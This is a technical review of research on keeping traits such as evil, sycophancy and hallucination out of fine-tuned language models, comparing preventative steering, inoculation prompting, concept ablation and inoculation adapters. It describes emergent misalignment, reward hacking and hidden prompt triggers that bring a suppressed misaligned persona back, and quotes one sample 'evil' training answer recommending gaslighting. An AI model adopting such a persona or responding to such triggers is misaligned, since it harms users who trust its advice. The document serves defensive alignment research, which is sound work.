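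The filter matters because a model told to be evil often refuses. If those refusals were kept, the "evil" direction would be partly a refusal direction. For traits that a model can't or won't show on request, Riché and colleagues found that no pairs passed the filter, so they kept the 100 pairs with the largest gap in trait score. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses nearly the same method as *Persona Vectors*, with 2,400 answers per trait, to find directions for editing rewards.

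The direction may pick up some of the subject matter, because an evil answer and a kind answer differ in what they talk about as well as in character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this problem by running the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as cautious. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so any difference in their activations comes from how the prompt describes the speaker.

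### Flagging data before training

Chen and colleagues also used trait directions to screen training data. Their measure, the projection difference, is how much further the training answers extend along a direction than the model's own answers to the same questions. Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1.2. The difference of 1.9 is a warning that training on this data would push the model towards flattery. Developers can compute the measure for a whole dataset or for single examples, and drop those with the largest differences.

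This should work best when the trait is visible in the text. Insecure code is a harder case because it doesn't read as malicious, yet fine-tuning on it can cause the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) built directions from the text of four harmful datasets and found almost no overlap between these and the direction along which a misaligned model's answers differed from normal ones. They were not testing the projection difference, but their result is some reason to doubt that reading the training text is enough.

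### A steered training run

A steered run adds one operation to ordinary fine-tuning. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the residual stream h with h + εv at every token position, where v is the trait's fixed direction and ε sets the strength. The later layers, the loss and the backward pass all use the altered vector, and the optimiser updates the weights but not v. After training, the developers use the model without εv.

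According to Chen, the added vector already supplies the trait, so the optimiser changes the weights less to produce it. Grant and colleagues' experiments on gradients, described in the next section, show that this explanation is incomplete. In *Persona Vectors*, the method kept models from acquiring the traits when they were fine-tuned on data that would normally produce them, and it mostly preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

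The toy model makes the explanation concrete. Let the researcher supply an amount s of the trait during training, with everything else as before:

t = s + h1 + 0.2 h2

The starting error is 1 − s instead of 1, and each step still multiplies it by 0.48. Training settles when h1 + 0.2 h2 equals 1 − s, and this value remains after the researcher removes the supply.

| Supply s | h1 after training | h2 after training | Output with the supply | Output without it |
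|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.192 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.096 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.481 | −0.096 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.442 | 0.288 | 1 | 1.5 |

With a supply of exactly 1 there is no error, so neither route learns anything. This is the advantage over deleting the gradient for h1, which left the error for h2 to remove. With a supply of 1.5, the output starts too high, so training pushes both values below zero. With a negative supply, training pushes both values up, because the weights must make up for what the researcher took away as well as fit the data.

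Both kinds of overshoot appear in real models. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" data with preventative steering and then removed the vector, the model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the "evil" direction than the original model's. After ordinary training on the same data, they lay 5.7 units higher. Steering away from a trait during training can strengthen it. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misalignment direction, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 24 to 50 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19 to 28 percent in one with 32 billion. The result held in all three training runs at each size, and steering along random directions of the same size produced no such rise.

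The toy model is also too simple in predicting that the trait falls in a straight line as the supply grows. In Grant's experiments, ordinary training gave an "evil" score of 91.7 out of 100, and steering at strengths 1, 2 and 9 gave 63.3, 33.3 and 2.8. At strength 2 the activations had already overshot, but the model still gave many evil answers, so a trait is evidently more than a position along one direction.

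The toy model also has only one thing to learn, while a model trained on real data learns several at once. Grant and colleagues made a version of the "evil" data in which every answer was in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should not block. Ordinary training produced 99.4 percent capitals on held-out questions, but steering at strength 2 cut this to 50.8 percent. Strengths of 3 and above blocked nearly all of the evil, but they blocked the capitals too.

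### Learning new facts without learning to make things up

An alternative to steering during fine-tuning is to fine-tune normally and subtract the trait direction from the activations whenever someone uses the model. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods when the unwanted trait is a side effect of useful training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers.

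For a model, a new true fact is much like a made-up one, since both go beyond what it has already learned. Training on new facts can therefore teach the model those facts or teach it to state things in which it has low confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning did some of both. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but the model also hallucinated more on other questions.

Chen and Arditi then increased the strength of each kind of steering until hallucination fell back to its original level. Subtracting the direction from the finished model cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent and substantially reduced MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering left accuracy on the new facts at 79 percent and largely preserved MMLU accuracy. The finished model seems to use the direction when it recalls the new facts, so subtracting it at every answer also removes many of those facts. A model trained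 with preventative steering also runs without the added vector afterwards, but it evidently relies less on that direction to store what it has learned.

Preventative steering still lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the comparison covers only one small model and one trait. But it does match the two methods on how much they reduce hallucination, which many similar comparisons do not.

They also tested data that would not have taught the trait, training the same model on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers it had written itself. The "evil" score was already near zero and stayed there, while the scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. The toy model predicts this. If a model already has some amount b of a trait and training on the data would not change that amount, supplying s during training leaves it with b − s. MMLU accuracy barely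 changed. A developer who does not know whether a dataset is clean might therefore steer as a precaution, although MMLU does not measure whether a model has become too reluctant to agree with people who are right.

Preventative steering looks much weaker when the training answers are themselves hallucinations. Grant and colleagues found that it lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 on such data. They steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, so the number of layers could also explain the weaker result. Still, a trait is plausibly easier to keep out when the model could do well on the training data without it.

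### Supplying the trait with a prompt

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through text. Developers add an instruction to the fine-tuning examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment greatly reduced the misalignment, while the model still learned the narrow habit that each dataset taught. On GPT-4.1-mini, the rate of misalignment fell from about 20 to about 3 percent, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The method needs no access to the network's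 internals, so it works through a company's fine-tuning service. Its main weakness is that the model may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts brought the misalignment back, including "You write insecure code", even though that prompt did not appear in training and does not ask for anything broader.

### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run, in which nothing stops the model from learning the unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues then compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models to find directions in which they differ. They find candidates either with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which the differences vary most, or among the entries of a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate each candidate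 most strongly and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept. In Riché's version, a language model reads the 20 strongest passages at each end of a direction, describes what they have in common, and scores how relevant this is to the unwanted concept. Any direction that scores at least 70 out of 100 is added to the list of unwanted directions.

The real run then removes the listed directions from the activations at three layers spread through the network. If the columns of a matrix Q are the directions, scaled to length one and at right angles to each other, the software replaces h with

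h − QQᵀh

The product Qᵀh measures how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying that product by Q gives the vector to subtract from h. For example, if the only direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 0), the activation extends 3 units along the direction. The software subtracts (1.8, 2.4), leaving (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along the direction.

The projection is part of the network's computation, so the chain rule applies it to the gradient as well. A gradient g from the later layers becomes g − QQᵀg, so the earlier layers receive no training signal to produce the concept. The later layers also can't use the concept where the projection has removed it. The developers take the projection out after training.

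This method includes the gradient deletion that failed in the toy model, and also removing h1 from the forward pass does not help. The output becomes 0.2 h2, and h2 still grows towards 5. But whether that is a failure depends on what the output represents. Suppose t measures how well the model writes insecure code, which the data require. Let h1 be a malicious character, which writes insecure code readily and also affects everything else the model does, and let h2 be a narrow coding habit. In ordinary training, the malicious character supplies nearly all of the output. With h1 removed, the narrow habit slowly takes over, and the model ends up writing insecure code at almost full strength without any malice. The developers now want the model to use this second route, which earlier prevented them from keeping out a trait the data required.

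The results on emergent misalignment are consistent with this explanation. When models were trained on insecure code, CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, according to Drake and Eberstadt's account of the original paper. Casademunt and colleagues also applied the method to spurious cues, using multiple-choice tasks where an irrelevant property of the text pointed to the right answer throughout training. The cue is easier to learn than the property the developers intended, and removing its direction is meant to make the model rely on the intended property instead.

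Drake and Eberstadt tested for a shortcut more directly. Before any training, they nudged a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model along its misalignment direction and measured the loss. The loss fell more steeply on insecure code than on secure code, with slopes of −0.52 and −0.37, and a random direction had almost no effect. They then removed the misalignment direction during fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter. Among coherent answers in prose, 2.0 percent were misaligned, against 5.1 percent when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code at close to the usual rate, 8.0 percent against 10.4. The percentages are small, but the reduction in misaligned answers appeared in all three training runs.

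### When the data call for the trait itself

Nadaf applied the same kind of projection to harder material, in which the model learns to give openly bad advice. Removing a small set of directions, found before training, from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. But the model also stopped giving the kind of bad advice it had been trained on, and its score for that narrow behaviour dropped from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf warns that both results come from the same alignment ratings, so the second isn't independent evidence. Still, giving reckless advice in one field is arguably part of being a reckless adviser, so a model that cannot represent such a character may be unable to learn the narrow behaviour either.

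In a further run, Nadaf projected the directions out of the weight gradients and left the activations alone. Misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the projection, and the model learned most of the narrow task. This run trained fewer of the network's matrices than the first, so the two can't be compared cleanly. The result is consistent with the objection that if a direction is deleted only from the gradient, the model can still read the concept in its activations and learn to use it.

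Subtracting a direction backfired in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with bad medical advice, which they take as evidence that removing a direction can backfire when the data are openly harmful. Subtraction pushes the activations past zero, and the optimiser can change the weights to compensate. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights do, so changing them cannot counteract it. Nadaf's result suggests that projection does prevent misalignment on openly harmful data, but also keeps the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the data teach.

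It is less clear how long the protection lasts. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selected a small set of features that control misalignment and discouraged the model from strengthening them, which is a gentler restriction than removing them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent across six kinds of training data, without harming performance on the task. With prolonged training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. A slow second route, like h2 in the toy model, would produce the same pattern, and a short run could make the method look safer than it is.

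CAFT also takes more preparation than steering, because someone has to interpret directions for every new model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* raises this objection and notes that the method had been tried against emergent misalignment on only two models.

### Inoculation adapters and a wider comparison

Riché and colleagues proposed a third way to supply a trait, using weights instead of a vector or a prompt. They first train a low-rank adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task data. Because the model already has the trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. At the end, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The first adapter's data can be unrelated to the task, and in their tests matching the two made no significant difference.

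Their comparison is also the broadest test of preventative steering and CAFT so far, with nine set-ups and five model families. In each set-up, the training data combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and both should carry over to new questions. For example, one dataset contains dangerous advice in French about extreme sports, and the aim is a model that speaks French without becoming misaligned. This test is stricter than checking whether a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned, because a method that blocks all generalisation would pass the easier test.

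On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. A second version, which learns how strongly to apply the frozen adapter at each token, kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one better. CAFT did worse than the best methods on the two measures combined. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking changed a lot between set-ups. In the four set-ups about misalignment, Riché and colleagues also favoured preventative steering and inoculation prompting by reporting the best of three prompts for each. CAFT had no such choice of variants, and it took its directions from the inoculation adapter, whereas Casademunt's version takes them from a model trained on the task. Riché and colleagues argue that using the adapter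 is fairer and gives cleaner directions, but it means the original method has not been tested in this comparison.

Adapters have the clearest advantage for traits that a model cannot show on request. In one set-up, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by a different amount. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. All three versions of the inoculation adapter produced models that spoke French and did not reliably use the cipher, although the training answers contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting failed because a model can't follow an instruction to use a cipher it doesn't know. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three set-ups of this kind. In the third, which used a base model and involved sycophancy, only the adapters helped.

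Adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did. After inoculation prompting, some models became misaligned again when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", presumably because the wording resembles the training prompt. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this sort with the basic adapter in three set-ups, and an automated search in two of them also found none. The adapter versions that kept more of the wanted trait did leave some triggers, but weaker ones than prompting left. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, so the protection depends on the trait the adapter carries.

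### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it left MMLU accuracy intact, but MMLU does not measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested refusal in three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, and then measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench set that it carried out.

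| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 | Hallucination, strength 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 | Sycophancy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination made all three models refuse far more of these requests but did little to reduce hallucination. The hallucination score stayed at 70 percent or above on every model. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the score was still above 96 percent. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs and coherence held steady, so the usual checks would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

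Steering may partly be undoing damage from the training data. At strength 0, the models trained on hallucinations complied with many more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data itself weakens refusal. The hallucination direction may also partly represent answering when the model should decline. Adding it during training would then make the model more likely to decline afterwards, which is the same overshoot as in the toy model, but in a related trait.

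Steering can make a model safer by accident, but it can also make it less safe, as sycophancy steering did on Llama. The measured effect also depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy steering left the HarmBench figure unchanged. The model looked safer on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where its score fell from 67 to 61 percent, but less safe on XSTest, where compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 percent.

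Tang and colleagues also steered finished models, but they used the original ones, which had never learned the traits, so their results don't show which kind of steering is better. They chose the layers for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up from the 7B model and did not test alternatives. Each figure comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. The 3.7-point rise on Llama could easily be noise, but the falls of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering probably aren't, because they are so large and consistent across the three models.

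## Forcing the gradient away from a trait

Chen's explanation of preventative steering is that the added vector leaves the optimiser less to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by measuring the gradient along a trait direction and then changing that gradient during training. They found that at strengths where steering works, the vector reverses the gradient's push towards the trait, and that it can do so while making the training data harder to predict. McGrath of Goodfire is a co-author, and the code is public.

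### Matching the strength of two defences

Most of the experiments fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 "evil" answers that the same model wrote after it had been told to be malicious. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolation. Training adjusts only low-rank adapters and usually runs for three epochs (passes over the data). Afterwards the model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, and a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence.

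This judge's evil scores are about 10 points lower than those of other judges. But when Llama-3.3-70B re-scored 192,000 answers, its scores did not significantly reverse any of the 5,005 differences that were significant in the first judge's scores. So the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

The main comparison is between preventative steering and inoculation prompting. Both have an adjustable strength, so comparing them at arbitrary settings would mean little. Steering's strength is set by ε, and inoculation's by the number of prompts in a small bank. Each prompt asks for evil, and one is drawn at random for each example and placed before the user's first message. A bigger bank protects less. The final evil score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

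To match inoculation and steering, they used the version of the data in which every answer is also in capital letters. They chose the smallest bank of prompts that let the model learn at least half as much capitalisation as it did without a defence, then the steering strength that came closest to the same result. This gave three prompts and ε = 2. On held-out questions, the inoculated model wrote 54.8 percent of its letters as capitals, slightly more than the steered model. The evil score was 31.5 for the inoculated model and 37.5 for the steered model, compared with 91.9 for the model with no defence.

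### The sign of the gradient along a direction

Grant and colleagues' main measurement is a cosine between the activation gradient and the trait direction v, averaged over the tokens t of a text:

C = average over t of cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v)

L is the loss and hₜ is the residual stream at token t. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive C means the data push the activations further along the trait direction, which strengthens the trait, and a negative C means the data push them back, which weakens it.

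Before training, C averaged 0.0122 over 200 evil texts at layer 20. Adding the evil vector at ε = 2 changed it to −0.0214, and adding the inoculation prompts changed it to 0.0023. Small values are expected because Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. Random values would cancel out over thousands of tokens, but these consistently lean towards one sign.

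Adding a random vector of the same length also creates a push against that vector. But the data were not pushing the model in that direction, and the push towards evil remains, so random vectors give little protection.

C describes activations, whereas a training step changes weights. Let Jₜ be the matrix of how much each entry of hₜ would change per unit change in each weight up to that layer. To a first approximation, one plain step with learning rate η changes the activation at token t by

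Δhₜ ≈ −η Σᵤ Jₜ Jᵤᵀ ∂L/∂hᵤ

where u runs over all the tokens in the text. Each activation moves partly in response to gradients at other tokens, and the matrices can turn those gradients in new directions. A gradient along v is thus no guarantee that the activations will move along v.

Grant and colleagues checked this by taking one training step on each of 100 texts and measuring the activations before and after, with the steering vector off both times. Steering during the step turned the change in activations away from evil on every text at layer 20 and on 88 percent of texts at layer 16. Inoculation did so on 93 percent at layer 20 and 67 percent at layer 16. The cosine is evidently a decent guide to what the update does, at least over a single step.

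### Why the sign changes where the loss is lowest

Let L(ε) be the loss on a text when εv is added at every position. Increasing ε by a small amount δ adds δv to each activation hₜ, which changes the loss by about δ⟨∂L/∂hₜ, v⟩. Summing over positions and dividing by δ gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∂L/∂hₜ, v⟩

The right-hand side is the gradient's total projection onto the trait direction. With the sign reversed, it is the combined push along v.

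On evil text, adding a little of the evil vector makes the next token easier to predict, so the loss falls as ε increases. The slope is negative and the push is amplifying. Adding more of the vector makes the predictions too evil for the text or just worse, so the loss rises, the slope becomes positive, and the push is attenuating. The total push changes sign at the minimum, where the slope is zero.

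The toy model behaves the same way. With a supply s, its loss before training is ½(s − 1)², which is lowest at s = 1, where the push changes sign.

C differs from this sum because it averages directions and ignores the size of each token's gradient. To see how much this matters, Grant and colleagues measured 44 curves with different vectors, data and prompts. C always changed sign within 0.41 of the strength that gave the lowest loss, and the median gap was 0.18. A developer could therefore estimate where the push reverses by computing the loss at several strengths, without running a backward pass.

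For evil on Qwen2.5-7B, C crosses zero at a strength of about 0.56, well below the main setting of 2. Much higher strengths protect even better, although they make the data far harder to predict. On Qwen3-4B, for example, ε = 9 raised the loss by 3.3, so the probability of a typical correct token fell about 27-fold. Training with this vector still cut the final evil score from 90.4 to 12.7. Chen's explanation can't account for that, because the vector increased the error the optimiser had to remove.

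### Reversing the gradient and removing it

A cosine measured before training is only a correlation with what happens later. To test cause and effect, Grant and colleagues edited the gradient directly. Let g = −∂L/∂h be the push on an activation, let v have length one, and let a = ⟨g, v⟩ be the part of the push that lies along the trait direction. The three edits replace g as follows:

- Remove: g − av
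- Attenuate: g − av − |a|v
- Amplify: g − av + |a|v

Suppose v is (1, 0) and g is (0.3, −0.4), so the push is towards the trait. Removing the component along v gives (0, −0.4), attenuating flips its sign to give (−0.3, −0.4), and amplifying changes nothing. If g were (−0.3, −0.4), attenuating would change nothing and amplifying would give (0.3, −0.4). The second component stays at −0.4 in every case.

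They made these edits for every token, at the output of all 28 layers, during one epoch of training on evil data. The table gives the final evil scores, including those from runs that combined an edit with one of the defences.

| Defence | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

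Without a defence, removing the component made almost no difference, but reversing it prevented nearly all of the evil. The same edits along a random direction left the undefended score between 90.2 and 91.8, so the effect depends on the direction.

Removal fails, as McGrath predicted, because gradients in other directions can still move activations along v, as the equation for Δhₜ shows. Reversal adds a push in the opposite direction, which can cancel this movement. A researcher who had tried only removal might have wrongly concluded that the evil direction played no part in learning the trait.

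The edits also work on harmless data. Ordinary training on normal, helpful answers left the evil score at zero, but forced amplification on the same answers raised it to 97.7 by the end of the epoch. This is strong evidence that pushing along the direction is enough to teach the trait, though it is not very surprising, since adding the same vector to a finished model also makes its answers evil. Preventative steering almost entirely blocked the effect of forced amplification, and the score never rose above 1.0 during training. With inoculation prompting, it still reached 73.6.

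### What forcing does to the model

Forced amplification badly damaged the model's coherence, which was 31.0 after training on evil data, compared with 89.4 without the edit. After training on normal data, it was 47.5, which means many of the answers the judge scored as evil were also partly nonsense. Attenuation did less damage, leaving coherence at 81.8 after one epoch.

Attenuation also fails if it continues for long enough. Over three epochs, the training loss first fell to 2.03, then climbed to 7.61. The final model's evil score was zero, but only because it produced strings of disconnected words. The activations averaged −22.8 along the evil direction at the start of training. They ended at −859.8 under forced attenuation, whereas they moved to −30.2 and stayed there under preventative steering.

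In the toy model, the runaway comes from reversing the sign of h1's gradient. Each step then subtracts 0.5e from h1 and adds 0.1e to h2, where e is the current error, so the output falls by 0.48e and the error grows to 1.48e. After ten steps the error is about 50 and the output is about −49. With a supply of 1.5 and ordinary gradients, the push instead shrinks as the weights adjust, so training settles.

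The same thing happened in Qwen, where, with the vector present, C faded from −0.0226 to −0.0040 over training on the texts the researchers tracked. Forcing the sign keeps the push from fading, so small changes keep adding up. Preventative steering has limits too. At a strength of 100, activations reached −862.0 and coherence fell to zero, as if the researchers had forced the gradient.

McGrath's advice not to fight backprop therefore seems to apply to reversing a gradient as well as deleting one. Grant and colleagues use the forced edits only to show the direction of the effect and do not recommend them for training models.

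### How much of preventative steering the reversal explains

Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction left about 70 percent of steering's protection intact. The score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 89.6 that the same removal gave without steering. This suggests that steering does more than reverse the gradient along that direction.

The changed gradients are consistent with this. For each of 200 texts, Grant and colleagues subtracted the ordinary gradient from the gradient under steering. One direction accounted for 65.2 percent of the total squared difference, so steering changes the gradient in a fairly similar way across texts. But this direction had a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector, and at most about 8 percent of the whole difference could lie along the evil direction. The edits show that the reversal matters, but it is a small part of steering's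 effect on the gradient.

The toy model offers one explanation for the rest. Supplying 1.5 reverses the push on h2 as well as h1, so h2 still moves away from the trait even if a researcher removes h1's gradient. In a real network, the added vector similarly changes the error that reaches every direction.

After training with the vector, the model had a C of 0.0308 on evil text when the vector was removed, up from 0.0122 before training. Its weights had adapted to the vector, so without it the evil data now pushed the model more strongly towards the trait. This suggests that a later fine-tuning run on similar data without steering could bring the trait back quickly, which would be worth testing because companies often fine-tune the same model several times.

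### Why inoculation prompting is different

Anthropic researchers also developed inoculation prompting, and the company described preventative steering as a variant of it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt narrows the gap between the model's existing behavior and the behavior in the training data, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt the trait generally. This is close to Chen's explanation of steering, and it fits prompting better.

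In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, inoculation left an evil score of 64.1 and steering left 62.5 at matched strengths. Before training, though, the inoculation prompts lowered the loss on evil text by 0.63, while the steering vector raised it by 0.39. Inoculation adapters seem more like prompts in this respect, since Riché and colleagues found that attaching one lowered the initial loss.

Inoculation moves C close to zero, but neutralising the push towards evil can't be the whole reason it protects the model. In the removal experiment, the undefended model was just as evil without the push. Removing the push from an inoculated model also made no difference, with scores of 1.2 before and 1.1 after.

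Grant and colleagues also tried to imitate inoculation with vectors. They measured the average change that the prompts caused at each layer, then added those changes at all 28 layers during training. This protected the model, which had an evil score of 13.0. But the resulting gradients were less similar to those under inoculation (average cosine 0.43) than the undefended gradients were (0.67). How inoculation works is still unexplained. A more careful imitation might match its gradients more closely, because adding the full change at every layer compounds it, as the changes added at earlier layers carry through to later ones.

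The model also seems to partly link the trait to the prompt, showing it less when the prompt is absent. The prompt's meaning matters too. If association were the only cause, any fixed prompt should work, but neutral instructions and irrelevant facts left at least 92 percent of the evil in place. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt for the test, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the inoculated model, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. Most of the evil that the defended models learned was apparently tied to the system prompt they trained with.

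*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how serious such a link can be, using data that lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler. Inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when the model had no system prompt. In those nine, various system prompts brought it back at rates of up to nearly 100 percent, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. The results varied widely between runs and between the two inoculation prompts tested. Steering doesn't leave quite this kind of trigger, because a user cannot type a steering vector into a chat, but it may leave others. Nadaf found that an inoculation-style prompt brought misalignment back in a defended model, though this finding rests on a single test point.

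### Which defence protects better

The next table compares the two at the closest match in how much capitalisation each lets through.

| Trait and model | No defence | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
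| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |

Inoculation did about as well as steering in two rows and much better in four, but the matching was only approximate. On Llama, the inoculated model learned 83 percent capitals and the steered model 97 percent, and for hallucination the figures were 41 and 65 percent. Some of inoculation's lead may therefore come from blocking all learning more strongly.

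Steering also needs a good direction. Qwen3-4B refused to write evil answers when asked, so the usual method produced a direction that separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it gave no protection. Grant and colleagues had to build a different direction by running the model on evil text that Qwen2.5-14B had written.

How selectively inoculation works depends heavily on how researchers train the model. Tan's prompt about Spanish did not stop the model from learning to write in capitals. But when Grant used the same prompt with his usual recipe and answers translated into Spanish, only 35 percent of the capitals remained. Computing the loss on the response alone, rather than on the prompt too, raised this to 92 percent, and Tan's full recipe raised it to 98 percent. When the model had written the Spanish answers itself, however, only 58 percent remained even with Tan's recipe.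 The reverse experiment did not replicate, as a prompt about capitals suppressed most of the Spanish under Tan's recipe too.

The results also depend on training time. The three-prompt bank gave an evil score of 1.2 in the one-epoch runs and 31.6 after three epochs, which agrees with Anthropic's warning that more epochs sometimes weaken inoculation. Steering changed less, from 23.6 to 33.3. A comparison after one epoch would therefore have made inoculation look far stronger than steering, although the same settings give similar scores after three.

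Some evidence for inoculation also comes from larger-scale training. Riché and colleagues cite work in which it reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking (earning reward by a shortcut) by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning. They note a risk specific to that setting, which is that a prompt permitting bad behaviour can lead the model to explore more of it.

### When the model already has the trait

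Steering clearly outperforms inoculation when the model has already learned the trait before the defence begins. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to an evil score of 91.7, then trained it further on the same evil data. With no defence, the score was 91.4 after the further training. Steering lowered the score by 61.0 points at a strength of 2 and by 88.4 points at a strength of 9. Inoculation with banks of one to ten prompts lowered it by at most 1.6 points.

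Steering lowered the evil score by nearly the same amount whether the model began with or without the trait. The two reductions differed by at most 2.8 points at every strength tested from both starting points. The toy model predicts this, because training settles at the same output whether h1 and h2 start at zero or at the values that already produce the trait.

Inoculation probably fails here because a model that is already evil can predict evil text well, so the prompt cannot lower the loss much. Grant and colleagues saw this in the gradient on a milder set of evil data, where C was 0.0141 for the original model and −0.0039 after the model had learned the trait. Steering creates its own push away from the trait, whether or not the data is surprising.

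The difference is one of degree. A model trained on the milder data had an evil score of 34.3. More training on the same data lowered it to 30.3 with no defence, to an average of 25.5 with single inoculation prompts, and to 2.1 with steering. Single prompts worked better after a shorter first run, lowering one model's score from 41.3 to 23.8, compared with 32.5 after further training alone. Steering also reduced every other trait the researchers had taught this model except hallucination. For example, pirate speech fell from 87.9 to 12.9 with steering and to 80.2 with inoculation.

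### Using the cosine as a forecast

Developers can compute the cosine before any training, with one forward and backward pass over a few hundred texts. If it reliably predicted which vectors would protect a model, they could compare many candidates with little compute.

Grant and colleagues tried this with a vector for one trait and data for another. The evil vector produced a strong attenuating push, of −0.037 or below, along both the evil and sycophancy directions. The sycophancy vector's push reached −0.044 along its own direction but never went below −0.003 along the evil direction. The evil vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy. At a strength of 5, the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

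A similar measurement on Qwen3-4B correctly indicated whether steering would work for two traits that had not been used to develop the method on that model. Steering reversed an amplifying push along the pirate direction, and training with it cut the pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5. The push along the hallucination direction was already attenuating without a defence, so steering had nothing to reverse and barely changed the score, from 99.2 to 98.5. Inoculation lowered that score to 56.3, which shows that a defence was possible.

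The main failure is hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering gave little protection despite a favourable forecast. The data initially pushed towards the trait, the vector reversed that push at a strength of about 1.14, and at the matched strength of 9, C changed more than for most other traits. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, hallucination was also harder to suppress than sycophancy on two of three models. At the highest strength, it ended at 77.3 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 94.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, against 59.8 and 27.9 percent for sycophancy. But on Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy was harder to suppress, at 76.4 percent against 70.0 for hallucination.

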